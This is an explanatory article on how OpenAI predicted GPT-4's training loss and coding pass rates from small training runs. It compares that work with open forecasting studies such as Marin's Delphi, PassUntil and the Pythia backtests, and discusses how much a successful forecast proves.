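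The earlier test run with GPT-3.5 also helped. OpenAI said that it fixed the bugs it found and improved its theoretical foundations, and that this work made GPT-4's training more stable than any of its previous runs. It did not say what the bugs or the theoretical improvements were.

A test run of this kind can reveal problems that small experiments miss, such as faults that occur only when many machines work together for weeks. If fixing these problems changed how well models learned, OpenAI would have needed new small runs to predict GPT-4's performance, because the earlier ones came from a different training setup. OpenAI's statement that the small models used the same methodology as GPT-4 suggests that it used runs from the corrected system.

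### Open forecasts of loss

Other groups have published loss forecasts and explained how they made them. Gadre and colleagues fitted their formula to five runs, the largest with 411 million parameters, which together took about 100 hours on an A100 GPU. They used it to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, and of another with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. Each of these larger runs used roughly 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined. In a preliminary check with 20 tokens per parameter at every size, the trend from the small models passed through the results for both larger sizes.

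This was an easier task than OpenAI's. The team chose its small models from a search over 435 configurations and excluded those in one range of compute, which had done better than the trend. It suspected that more updates had helped them. The team also ran smaller searches at the two target sizes and kept the best configurations. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's learning rate was a tenth of the others'. A developer that can afford only one large run has to choose its settings without such searches when making a forecast.

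Yao and Wang relied on μP instead. They searched for good settings at a width of 256, transferred them to other widths, and fitted a power law with a floor to the training losses of models with up to 194 million parameters. The curve predicted the training loss of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. This worked for several combinations of settings close to the best one, but the power law fitted less well for settings far from it.

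In Yao and Wang's expanded version, nanoLM, the largest forecasts were for models with 26 billion and 52 billion parameters, each about 15 times larger than the largest model in its fit. Both forecasts were successful according to the paper, but they saved less compute than the difference in model size suggests, because the small runs used 13% to 14% as much compute as the full-size one. The target runs were also short, with the 52-billion-parameter model trained on only 10.5 billion tokens, or 0.2 per parameter. If the published formulas count parameters in billions, as the fitted constants suggest, even a forecast of no improvement would have been fairly close, because the predicted loss fell by only about 1% between the largest small model and the 26-billion-parameter target, and by about 3% for the 52-billion-parameter target.

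The developers of Cerebras-GPT, a 2023 family of open models, also used μP. *YuLan-Mini* (2024), a paper on another open model, reports that they found the best learning rate stayed quite stable as the models got larger. The nanoLM paper reports a slightly smaller fitting error than that of Cerebras-GPT. Fitting error measures how closely a curve matches the runs it was fitted to, not how well it predicts a larger run.

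The strongest open result comes from Marin, a Stanford project that develops language models in public. In 2026 it released Delphi, a series of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP each. Marin registered a forecast for the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's page for one of the smaller models, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the run.

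Delphi's recipe sets the hyperparameters by rule. For example, the learning rate includes a correction factor of (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest run, this factor alone cuts the learning rate to about 19% of its reference value. The optimiser also holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant during training, which makes weight decay unnecessary and leaves one less setting to tune at each size.

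An error of 0.2% is far below the 4% mentioned in the MIT article, and small enough that a bug making a run 1% worse would be noticeable. Marin's result makes OpenAI's claim more plausible, although OpenAI extrapolated about 33 times further in compute.

Marin has since registered a forecast for a different type of model. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, May 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (here, 16 billion of 129 billion). The team predicted a loss of 2.252 before the run began, and the model's actual loss was lower. A lower loss is good for a developer, but it is still a forecasting error, and a large error in this direction would suggest that the small runs had been poorly tuned.

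### When small runs mislead

Some training methods help small models more than large ones, and others do the reverse. An improvement on small models carries over to large ones if the method lowers the whole curve without changing its slope, as better architectures did in the Baidu study, but it may not if the slope changes. The next table compares the invented curve from the previous section with the curve for a new method, whose loss is 0.26·C^(−0.095) + 1.

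| Compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Usual method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.995 | 1.966 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.628 | 1.624 |
| 10⁻² | 1.396 | 1.403 |
| 1 | 1.250 | 1.260 |

The new method is 1.5% better in the smallest run and 0.8% worse at GPT-4's scale. A developer who tested it only at 10⁻⁶ and adopted it for the large run would expect an improvement and get a higher loss. The forecast would still be correct if all the small runs had used the new method, because the fitted curve would then include its flatter slope. An effect that begins only at scales beyond the largest small run is much harder to allow for.

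In *Tensor Programs V*, wider models trained with the standard setup and a low learning rate kept reaching lower losses until the trend failed at a width of 2,048. Training only the narrower models would have given no warning of this. Under μP, wider models did at least as well as narrower ones almost throughout training, in a test of widths from 256 to 32,768. The paper suggests checking for this pattern early in a run, which takes little compute, to find mistakes in an implementation of μP.

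Repeated data can also break the trend. If model size and data grow equally, 10,000 times more compute requires about 100 times more tokens. The small runs may use only fresh text while the large run has to go through the same text several times, and repeated text teaches a model less. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that with a fixed dataset, adding parameters or repetitions eventually led to overfitting, where a model fits its training text better but does worse on new text. They restored a power law in the number of parameters by tuning weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. The best value was 30 times the standard one. μP offers no reliable rule for setting weight decay, so a developer could transfer the learning rate correctly and still miss the forecast.

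Loss can be predicted when training data is repeated if the formula accounts for the repetition. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained 200-million-parameter models on medical papers and legal cases, repeating each dataset a varying number of times. They fitted a curve to seven repetition counts and used it to predict the loss at five others, with typical errors of 0.004 for the medical papers and 0.006 for the legal cases. As the curve had indicated, the loss was lowest at 11 repetitions for the medical papers and 12 for the legal cases. But these forecasts were for new repetition counts at a model size the researchers had already trained. When they fitted several sizes together, they estimated a separate constant for each one, so the formula alone could not predict the loss of a larger model.

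Another risk is that training may become unstable only in large or long runs. The *YuLan-Mini* team chose settings on a model with 50 million parameters and found that training was still unstable at the target size, so they adopted μP. In 2025, Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model with largely the same recipe that had worked at 8 billion. The loss became unstable after 70,000 to 80,000 steps, and the team eventually had to change the setup to fix it. Once a developer changes a run partway through, its final loss no longer comes from the recipe used in the small runs, and a forecast based on them may be wrong for that reason alone.

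## How the coding pass rate was forecast

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4's programs would pass their tests on problems from HumanEval. This was harder than forecasting the loss, because small models fail most of these problems nearly every time.

### What HumanEval measures

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval to test Codex, an OpenAI model with extra training on Python code from GitHub. The benchmark has 164 problems. For each one, the model reads the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do, then writes the rest. A program counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's unit tests (7.7 on average), which run the function on chosen inputs and check the results.

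Many earlier benchmarks scored a program by how closely its text matched a reference solution. This is a poor measure of correctness, because two programs can look quite different and do the same job. When Chen and colleagues scored Codex's programs this way, wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

The researchers wrote HumanEval's problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published exercises. This gave less protection once HumanEval was public, because solutions to its problems could then have ended up in GPT-4's training set. OpenAI checked for such contamination when it reported GPT-4's benchmark scores.

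A language model chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can write a correct program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The pass rate for a problem is the share of a model's attempts that pass. The 12-billion-parameter version of Codex had a pass rate of 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for a problem that involves unscrambling a string.

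Pass rates also depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt per problem and 0.8 with 100 attempts, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A forecaster has to choose the temperature the same way for every model, or the trend will mix differences in ability with differences in sampling. OpenAI did not state which temperature it used.

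The training data matters even more. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each, while a GPT model of the same size without the extra training on code solved none. The accuracy of a pass rate forecast therefore depends on how closely the small models' training data matches the large model's.

### The formula

OpenAI reported an approximate power law of the form

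−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α·C^(−k)

where C is training compute, again as a fraction of GPT-4's, and pass_rate(C) is the pass rate on one problem of a model trained with that much compute. P is a set of problems, and E_P means the average over that set. The logarithm of a pass rate below 1 is negative, so the minus sign makes the whole left side positive. It is 0 if the model always solves every problem, and it grows as the pass rates fall. The constants α and k are positive, and the engineers estimate them from the small models.

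For GPT-4, C is 1, so the right side is just α. The constant k sets how fast the measure improves.

Unlike the formula for loss, this one has no floor. As compute grows, the right side approaches 0 and every pass rate approaches 1. The loss has a floor partly because a model can't be certain whether a programmer will name a variable "total" or "sum", but a program passes its tests with either name. Problems with ambiguous descriptions or faulty tests would still need a floor, since even a perfect programmer would sometimes fail them.

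OpenAI noted that performance on an individual problem occasionally gets worse as models grow. Averaging over a set of problems smooths out these reversals, but the resulting forecast doesn't predict performance on any particular problem.

### Why OpenAI averaged the logarithms

Suppose that a small model has pass rates of 0.9 and 0.01 on two problems, and a larger model has 0.9 and 0.1. The larger model is ten times better at the harder problem. The ordinary average hardly shows this, moving from 0.455 to 0.50. The negative mean log falls from 2.36 to 1.20:

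| Pass rates on the two problems | Ordinary average | Negative mean log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.01 | 0.455 | (0.11 + 4.61) / 2 = 2.36 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | (0.11 + 2.30) / 2 = 1.20 |

On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold improvement from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 1. Progress on hard problems therefore shows up in small models long before it affects their ordinary scores.

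The next table applies the formula to a single problem, with invented constants of α = 0.5 and k = 0.2.

| Compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Negative log of pass rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 7.92 | 0.04% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5.00 | 0.7% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.15 | 4.3% |
| 10⁻³ | 1.99 | 13.7% |
| 10⁻² | 1.26 | 28.5% |
| 10⁻¹ | 0.79 | 45.3% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 60.7% |

The middle column shrinks by the same factor, 0.63, at every step. The pass rate in the last column stays close to zero at first, then climbs and begins to level off. A forecaster who had models only up to 10⁻³ and drew a straight line through their last two pass rates would predict 42% for GPT-4 instead of 61%.

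There is also a theoretical argument for expecting a power law here. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, start from the fact that to write a particular solution a model has to produce every one of its tokens. The probability of the whole solution is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so its negative logarithm is the sum of the losses on those tokens. If the loss on each token falls as a power law with the same exponent and no floor, the sum does too, and the pass rate has the form

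pass rate = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. OpenAI's formula has the same shape with compute in place of model size.

This also explains why small gains in loss can produce large gains in pass rate. If the problem in the table has a 100-token solution, raising the typical probability of the right token from 95.1% to 99.5% raises the pass rate from 0.7% to 61%.

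The argument relies on strong assumptions. One correct solution must be far more likely than all others, although most programming problems have many, and the loss on every token of that solution must approach zero. Hu and colleagues point out elsewhere in the paper that a pass rate cannot generally be calculated from the loss on a reference answer, partly because a problem can have many correct solutions. The derivation makes the power law plausible, but whether it holds for real problems has to be measured.

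### Sorting the problems by difficulty

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six buckets by difficulty, based on how the smaller models performed on them. It made a separate forecast for each bucket, extrapolating over at least a 1,000-fold increase in compute. OpenAI registered the forecasts before GPT-4's training ended.

Sorting helps because problems of different difficulty improve at different speeds. Hu and colleagues published pass rates for an easy and a hard HumanEval problem in a series of their own models:

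| Parameters | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 billion | 0.4% | 0 |
| 0.1 billion | 5.1% | 0 |
| 0.2 billion | 35.1% | 0 |
| 0.5 billion | 36.3% | 0.06% |
| 0.9 billion | 56.8% | 0.19% |
| 1.5 billion | 79.7% | 0.81% |

The easy problem accounts for almost all of the ordinary average of these two columns. Across the three largest models, the hard problem's pass rate rises thirteenfold, but this adds less than half a percentage point to the average. Once the easy problem's pass rate is close to 100%, further progress has to come from the hard problem, and a curve fitted to the average would contain very little information about that problem.

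Averaging logarithms reduces this difficulty without removing it. A sum of power laws with different exponents is not itself a power law, because the terms that shrink more slowly make up a growing share of the sum as compute increases. Suppose that the negative log pass rate is 0.1·C^(−0.4) for one problem and 0.4·C^(−0.1) for another. A power law fitted to their average at C = 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ predicts 0.13 for GPT-4 (C = 1), but the true average is 0.25. The forecast for the geometric mean pass rate would therefore be 88%, and the result would be 78%. Hu and colleagues proved the general result for tasks with several steps, and the same algebra applies to a set of problems. The error is smaller if the problems in a bucket improve at similar rates.

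### Which problems could be forecast

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a single problem that a small model never solved would make that model's average log pass rate unusable. OpenAI therefore limited the forecast to a set of problems and models in which every model solved every problem at least once, given some large number of attempts. Including very weak models gives a longer trend to extrapolate but excludes more problems.

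To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success on a problem, a forecaster needs roughly 3/p attempts, where p is the model's pass rate. If the pass rate is 0.001, the chance that n attempts all fail is 0.999^n, which drops to 5% when n is about 3,000. A pass rate of 0.0001 requires about 30,000 attempts. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem, and on their problem with a pass rate of 0.005, all 200 would have failed about 37% of the time.

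A single success also gives only a rough estimate of the pass rate. One success in 3,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.00001 to 0.002 (a 95% confidence interval), which is a wide range on a logarithmic scale. Measuring the logarithm to within about 0.1 takes around 100 successes, or 100,000 attempts at a pass rate of 0.001. Averaging over a bucket reduces the error, but it does not remove the bias that the selection rule can introduce. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.001 has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. If a forecaster keeps the problem only when that happens, the measured rate will average 0.0016. This makes weak models look better than they are, so the curve is too flat and the forecast for the large model is too pessimistic. More attempts would shrink this bias, but OpenAI did not publish how many it made.

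For some purposes, the problems this method excludes matter most. If every small model fails a problem in thousands of attempts, nobody can fit a curve to it, but a large model that begins to solve it has the kind of new ability a developer would want to know about in advance. OpenAI hypothesized that the power law would hold for all of HumanEval, but the six buckets excluded the 15 hardest problems, which were the obvious place to test this.

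### What OpenAI showed

OpenAI plotted the forecast for one bucket, the third easiest, which contains 23 problems, or about 14% of the benchmark. It called these predictions very accurate, and GPT-4's result lies close to the fitted curve. As with the loss, the text does not give the predicted value, the measured value or the constants.

OpenAI published no plots for the remaining buckets. It reported that the forecasts performed "almost as well" on them, the main exception being the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The one plotted bucket is therefore a success chosen from a group with at least one noticeable miss. The choice may be innocent, because OpenAI described the plotted subset as one where it could accurately estimate the log pass rate for several smaller models. That would have been more difficult in the harder buckets.

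OpenAI did not explain why the forecast missed on the easiest problems. The formula may need a floor after all. If a few easy problems have ambiguous descriptions or faulty tests, pass rates on them will stop short of 1, and this matters most in a bucket where the other problems are nearly solved. Another possibility is a selection effect. Because the problems were sorted by the small models' results, some are in the easiest bucket partly because those models did unusually well on them by chance, which would not carry over to GPT-4.

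The miss may also have been small in terms of the pass rate itself. Near a pass rate of 1, the logarithmic measure magnifies differences that hardly affect a user. If the forecast was 99% and the result 95%, the negative log would be 0.051 instead of 0.010, about five times the prediction, although the model failed only four more times per hundred attempts.

### Why the forecast does not give GPT-4's benchmark score

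GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. The 67.0% could not have been derived from OpenAI's published forecast, even if the forecast was exactly right.

The first obstacle is that a mean log pass rate does not determine an ordinary average. Pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.50, and two pass rates of 0.3 average 0.30, but both pairs have a negative mean log of 1.20. With 23 problems, the same negative mean log is compatible in principle with any average from 0.30, if all the pass rates are equal, to nearly 0.96, if the model always solves 22 problems and almost never solves the last. The average can never be below the lower limit, which is the geometric mean of the pass rates, but that limit is usually too low to be a useful forecast.

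The score also covers all 164 problems. To predict it, a forecaster would need the spread of pass rates within each of the six buckets and an estimate for the 15 hardest problems, which account for 9 percentage points of the total. A separate curve for each problem would provide the spread, because the forecaster could convert each predicted logarithm back into a pass rate and then average the pass rates.

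### The PassUntil test

Hu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, did this in the first detailed open test of the idea, using a method they called PassUntil. They let a model keep trying a problem until it had succeeded r times, where r was as low as 1 or 2, rather than fixing the number of attempts in advance. If this took K attempts, they estimated the pass rate as r/K. Easy problems needed only a few attempts, while hard ones could take thousands, up to a limit of 10,000 for HumanEval.

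The estimate r/K is the most likely pass rate given the data, but with r = 1 it can be far too high on average, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. For a true pass rate of 0.001, the average value of 1/K is about 0.007. The error may partly cancel in a forecast if the small and large models are measured in the same way.

The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, each on 20 tokens per parameter. The first series learned only from code and the second from a mixture of code and other text. They fitted curves to the results of the six smaller models and predicted the pass rate of the largest, first with one curve for the average pass rate and then with a curve for each problem. For problems that the small models solved too rarely for this, they predicted the large model's loss on the reference solution and converted it to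 a pass rate, using the relation between loss and pass rate on easier problems.

| Training data | Measured pass rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| Code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |

The paper's headline forecast, 5.987%, was within 0.05% of the measured value. With a separate curve for each problem, the error in the second series was about 3%, while forecasts from one curve for the whole benchmark were 9% and 21% too high. But separate curves did worse on a task that involves identifying films from emojis, where their forecast was 19% too high and the forecast from one curve was 9% too low.

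An error as small as 0.05% was probably luck. The pass rates published for the easy and hard problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests 1,600 attempts at each problem. If every problem had that many attempts, random variation alone could shift the measured average by several tenths of a percent, so a second measurement of the same model would probably not have matched the forecast so closely.

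The test also extrapolated over a much smaller increase in compute than OpenAI's. The 2.4-billion-parameter model took only about 2.5 times as much compute as the largest of the six small models, and the small models together used 58% as much as it did. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried the method on much larger models. Their work is good evidence that small models make measurable progress on problems they nearly always fail, and that treating problems separately can improve a forecast, but it is weak evidence about extrapolating to 1,000 times as much compute.

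### Tests over longer distances

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far such forecasts can reach in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and included versions saved partway through training, so their data covered about five orders of magnitude of compute. The tasks were 128 school math word problems from GSM8K and 128 competition math problems from MATH.

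The researchers made at least 16,384 attempts per problem with each model, for a total of about 900 million. The paper estimates that GSM8K alone took over 81,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor and cost more than $112,000. The formula for this estimate seems to contain an error, since it uses 320,000 attempts per problem where the text gives 32,000. With 32,000, the estimate falls to about 8,100 hours and $11,000, which is still a lot for evaluating small models on 128 problems.

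Their formula was

−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

where E₀ is a floor, C₀ and α are constants, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems. The k here is a number of attempts and has nothing to do with the exponent k in OpenAI's formula. To estimate pass@k, the researchers used a method from Chen and colleagues. If c of n attempts succeeded, they calculated the share of all possible groups of k attempts that include at least one success, which is 1 − (n−c choose k)/(n choose k). With one success in 200 attempts, for example, exactly half of all groups of 100 contain it, so the estimate of pass@100 is 0.5.

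Schaeffer and colleagues took the logarithm of the average pass rate, whereas OpenAI averaged the logarithms. In the earlier example, where one problem's pass rate rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and the other's stays at 0.9, the negative log of the average falls only from 0.79 to 0.69, while the negative mean log falls from 2.36 to 1.20. The newer measure is therefore much less sensitive to progress on hard problems, but it can include problems that a model never solves, and it converts directly into a benchmark score.

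To test the forecasts, the researchers fitted the curve to all the models below a compute limit, predicted the result for the largest fully trained Pythia model, and then repeated this with higher limits. With one or 100 attempts per GSM8K problem, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. The error in the negative log of the pass rate then settled at around 10%. For a pass rate of 5%, that error would mean a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%. With 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models within about 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the relative error was larger. Part of the reason may be that nearly every GSM8K problem is solved at least once in 10,000 attempts, which brings the negative log close to zero and makes small errors large in relative terms, as in OpenAI's easiest bucket.

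The fitted floor describes how the Pythia results level off over the measured range and should not be taken as a limit on larger models. With one attempt, the floor for GSM8K was about 2, which taken literally would cap the pass rate at 14% regardless of compute. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K, although its training data included part of the GSM8K training set. The floor shrank with more attempts and was practically zero at around 100.

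On this evidence, OpenAI's forecast covered at least ten times more compute than the method can reliably handle, and Schaeffer and colleagues describe the compute-based law as brittle in their setting. But their setting was less favourable than OpenAI's in several ways. The Pythia models did not follow one recipe, as a forecast requires, because their ratio of training tokens to parameters varied. By the end of training, all of them had seen about 300 billion tokens, which is 25 tokens per parameter for the largest and over 20,000 for the smallest. The researchers left out the most extreme cases, but the ratio still varied widely. They also used models from the middle of training, as Kaplan's team had done. OpenAI trained its small models specifically for the forecast and sorted its problems by difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that future work should measure how much sorting or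 selecting problems helps.

The results for MATH were somewhat more encouraging because the exponent of the compute law stayed stable across three orders of magnitude. The researchers could not explain why the two sets of problems differed.

The researchers also tried predictors other than compute. A formula with separate terms for parameters and training tokens fitted the existing models more closely, but its forecasts for the largest model were not much better. Another formula used the probability that a model assigns to the benchmark's reference solutions. Its constants were already close to their final values when the fit included only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. However, a developer could not forecast over that range with this formula alone, because it uses the large model's own probability for the reference solutions, which would also have to be predicted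 before training. The three formulas had similar errors on the largest Pythia model.

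## How much a successful forecast proves

How much OpenAI's two forecasts prove depends on when the company made them, who could check them at the time, and how easily they could have been wrong.

### Fits, private forecasts and registered predictions

A researcher who already has every result can nearly always find a curve that comes close to them. A formula with three constants can usually pass exactly through three points, so an exact fit is no evidence that the formula will predict a fourth. A backtest is a stricter test, in which the researcher leaves out the largest model, fits a curve to the others and compares the curve's prediction with the largest model's result, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with the Pythia models. But a researcher who can look up that result can also keep changing the formula, or the choice of small runs, until the prediction matches it.

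A forecast made before the result exists removes that temptation. But if the forecaster keeps it private at first, outsiders have to trust the forecaster about its date, its content, and whether other forecasts failed.

A registered prediction is a forecast that someone writes down and dates before knowing the result. Outsiders can rely on it only if the record is kept where the forecaster cannot quietly change or withdraw it. Marin registered a forecast this way for its mixture-of-experts model, so anyone could see that the forecast missed. A company can register a number it wants to keep secret by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that contains the number. The code does not reveal the document, but anyone who later receives the document can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed.

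OpenAI says it forecast GPT-4's loss shortly after training began, but it did not publish the forecast until March 2023, together with the result. GPT-4 had finished training about seven months earlier, in August 2022.

The pass-rate forecasts are harder to classify, because OpenAI wrote that it "registered predictions" for them before training was complete. It named no public registry and no one outside the company who received a copy, so on the published evidence these forecasts were also private, though recorded internally.

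The deadline was also loose, because it fell at the end of training. Training probably lasted several months, and engineers can test a partly trained model at any point. OpenAI said that the pass-rate predictions used only information available before training started, but the deadline could not guarantee that, so readers have to take the company's word for this too.

### What OpenAI published

| Detail | Loss forecast | Pass-rate forecasts |
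|---|---|---|
| Formula | Published | Published |
| Fitted constants | Not published | Not published |
| Compute of the small runs | As a fraction of GPT-4's | As a fraction of GPT-4's |
| Forecast and result | On a plot, without figures | On a plot for one of six buckets, without figures |
| Other results | None | "Almost as well" in the other buckets, except mainly the easiest |
| Number of small runs in the fit | Not stated | Not stated |
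| Error bars or range | None | None |
| Forecasts for earlier large models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Readers can recover some of the missing numbers from OpenAI's plots, as researchers did for the Chinchilla paper. A careful reconstruction would show how closely the curve follows the plotted runs, but not whether OpenAI left any runs out or when it drew the curve.

The loss plot shows GPT-4 at about 1.2 bits per word, or 0.83 in natural logarithms. In November 2026, OpenAI put GPT-4 at about 0.91 on its current main evaluation dataset, which also comes from its internal codebase. The two figures differ by roughly 9% if the newer one uses natural logarithms, and by more if it uses bits. They are therefore unlikely to describe the same measurement, so the newer figure does not help check the 2023 forecast.

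The missing history of earlier forecasts may matter more. If GPT-4 was the first large model whose training performance OpenAI could accurately predict, the company either made no forecast for GPT-3.5, its earlier test run, or made an inaccurate one. It did not say which. If OpenAI made an inaccurate forecast and then fixed the method, an account of that would show how the method fails and whether engineers recognised the failure at the time.

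### OpenAI was the only witness

A sceptic can accept everything OpenAI wrote and still doubt how much it proves, partly because the company made the forecasts, measured the results and judged the match itself. It also had a commercial interest in appearing to understand its technology.

OpenAI is unlikely to have invented or badly distorted the result. The forecast was a tool for its own engineers, who would have gained nothing from a misleading curve. OpenAI also volunteered that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest coding problems, which it would have had little reason to mention if it were inventing a success.

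These replies do not address the milder worry that OpenAI described a moderately good result generously. "High accuracy" has no agreed meaning, and the people who chose the phrase had worked on the project.

An outside auditor could have held a copy of the predictions and compared them with the results without publishing any secrets. In the same report, OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing of its technologies.

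Later events show that the obstacle posed by the private codebase could also be overcome. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, in 2026 Microsoft measured one of its own models, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's evaluation set with OpenAI's permission and reported a loss of 0.819. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said the figure was directly comparable with OpenAI's because both companies' models use the same tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens.

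### One model is one test

GPT-4 was a single training run, so forecasting its performance correctly counts as one success. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success cannot rule out the possibility that the method works only one time in twenty. Ten successes in a row would rule out any failure rate above about 26%.

The six buckets of coding problems provide less evidence than they seem to, because they all tested the same model from the same run. If OpenAI had added more Python to the training data just before the run, GPT-4 would probably have beaten the forecasts in several buckets at once. The loss forecast also concerned code, so some of the same things could have made it wrong.

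Counting a successful forecast as simply right understates the evidence it provides. The loss could have taken many values, and a method with no real basis would seldom come within 1% of the true one. The small runs are also evidence, because a formula that fits their losses across about six orders of magnitude of compute has already passed some testing.

Whether the trend continues for another four orders of magnitude is a separate question, and GPT-4 was the only test of it that OpenAI published. Marin's successful forecast for Delphi supports the general method more than OpenAI's particular use of it.

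### OpenAI chose which results to show

OpenAI described at least seven forecasts for GPT-4, one of loss and six of pass rates, and plotted two of them. It may have made others, because its report describes HumanEval as "one such metric" among the more interpretable metrics that the company was learning to predict. OpenAI did not say whether it had tried to forecast any of the other metrics.

Selective publication can greatly weaken evidence even when every published result is true. Suppose a sound method forecasts within 1% nine times out of ten, and an unsound one does so two times out of ten. Someone who initially thinks the method is equally likely to be sound or unsound should become about 82% confident that it is sound after seeing one forecast succeed. Now suppose the company made five independent forecasts and would have published only a successful one. A sound method would almost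 always produce at least one success, but an unsound one would do so 67% of the time. The same published result should then raise confidence only to about 60%.

OpenAI's case was probably better than this. It summarised the results for the buckets it did not plot, and it had a technical reason for choosing the one it plotted. The loss forecast is less open to the objection, because loss on the codebase was the company's standard measure and an obvious choice.

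OpenAI could have settled how much the successful forecasts for GPT-4 prove by publishing a full list of its forecasts, with the predicted and measured value for each. This would have taken a few lines and would not have required disclosing GPT-4's size, data or compute.

### How hard the test was

OpenAI did not say in advance how large an error would count as a failure. This matters for loss, where a small percentage can represent a lot of compute. On the invented curve from the section on loss, where GPT-4's loss is 1.25 and the floor is 1, a run that ends slightly above its forecast performs like a much cheaper run that went well:

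| Final loss compared with the forecast | Equivalent share of the compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5% higher | 78% |
| 1% higher | 61% |
| 3% higher | 25% |

If OpenAI's forecast was accurate to within 0.5%, it was a demanding test of the training system. A forecast accurate only to within 3% would have been much less useful, because a bug that wasted three quarters of the compute could have gone unnoticed. It would still have been far better than assuming no improvement after the largest of the small runs, which on the same curve would have given a loss forecast 30% too high.

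The published coding forecast was easier in one way, because it covered only problems that the small models could already sometimes solve.

OpenAI also left most of GPT-4's measured performance out of its forecasts. The main text of its report has one table of 34 exam results and another of seven academic benchmarks, and neither table includes forecasts.

GPT-4's exam results would have been difficult to predict from its loss alone. GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 around the 90th. In AP Calculus BC, an American school exam marked from 1 to 5, the score rose from 1 to 4. But both models got 2 in AP English Language and 4 out of 6 in the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination. OpenAI could have learned from a perfect forecast of the loss that GPT-4 would be better at predicting text, but not which of these scores would change.

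### Forecasts by people without access

Outsiders also tried to predict GPT-4, with much less information. In February 2023, about a month before the release, an independent forecaster published estimates based on public data. The forecaster assumed that OpenAI had used between 2,000 and 15,000 A100 processors for one to six months, which gave a middle estimate of 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI later estimated 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times as much.

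The forecaster next estimated the model's loss by putting an assumed 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens into DeepMind's Chinchilla formula, which gave 1.87. The forecaster then drew a straight line through the estimated losses of five earlier models and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The predicted score for GPT-4 was 78.9%, though the forecaster's later review quoted it as 79.4%. GPT-4 actually scored 86.4%.

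The review put the relative error at 8.1% and called the prediction fairly accurate. A reader objected that the forecast implied 20.6% wrong answers, about one and a half times the true figure of 13.6%. Both descriptions of the error are correct, and the objection is a good one because even a large change in reliability moves the score by only a few points near the top of a scale.

It is more informative to compare the forecast with one that assumed no progress. The best score any other language model had achieved without special training for the test was 70.7%. A forecast of 70.7% would have been 15.7 points too low, while the actual forecast was 7 points too low. Rough public methods therefore predicted a little over half of the improvement.

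The forecast succeeded partly by luck. Two of the five models, GPT-3 and Gopher, had almost identical estimated losses of 2.00 and 1.99, but their MMLU scores were 43.9% and 60.0%. The line was also so steep that a 1% reduction in loss raised the predicted score by nearly 4 points, so a modest error in the loss would have made the forecast wrong.

The loss estimate itself was never properly tested. In the review, the forecaster tried to check it by converting the 1.2 bits per word on OpenAI's plot to natural-logarithm units, but divided by 0.69 instead of multiplying and got 1.73 rather than 0.83. Neither figure could have confirmed or refuted the estimate of 1.87, because the Chinchilla constants came from DeepMind's training text and OpenAI measured loss on its own code. The forecaster then worked backwards from GPT-4's MMLU score to a loss of 1.85, but this assumed the link between loss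 and score that the forecast was supposed to test.

The forecaster also expected GPT-4 to accept only text, but it can take images too. The forecaster guessed that it would handle 8,192 tokens at a time, which was right for one version, but another could handle 32,768.

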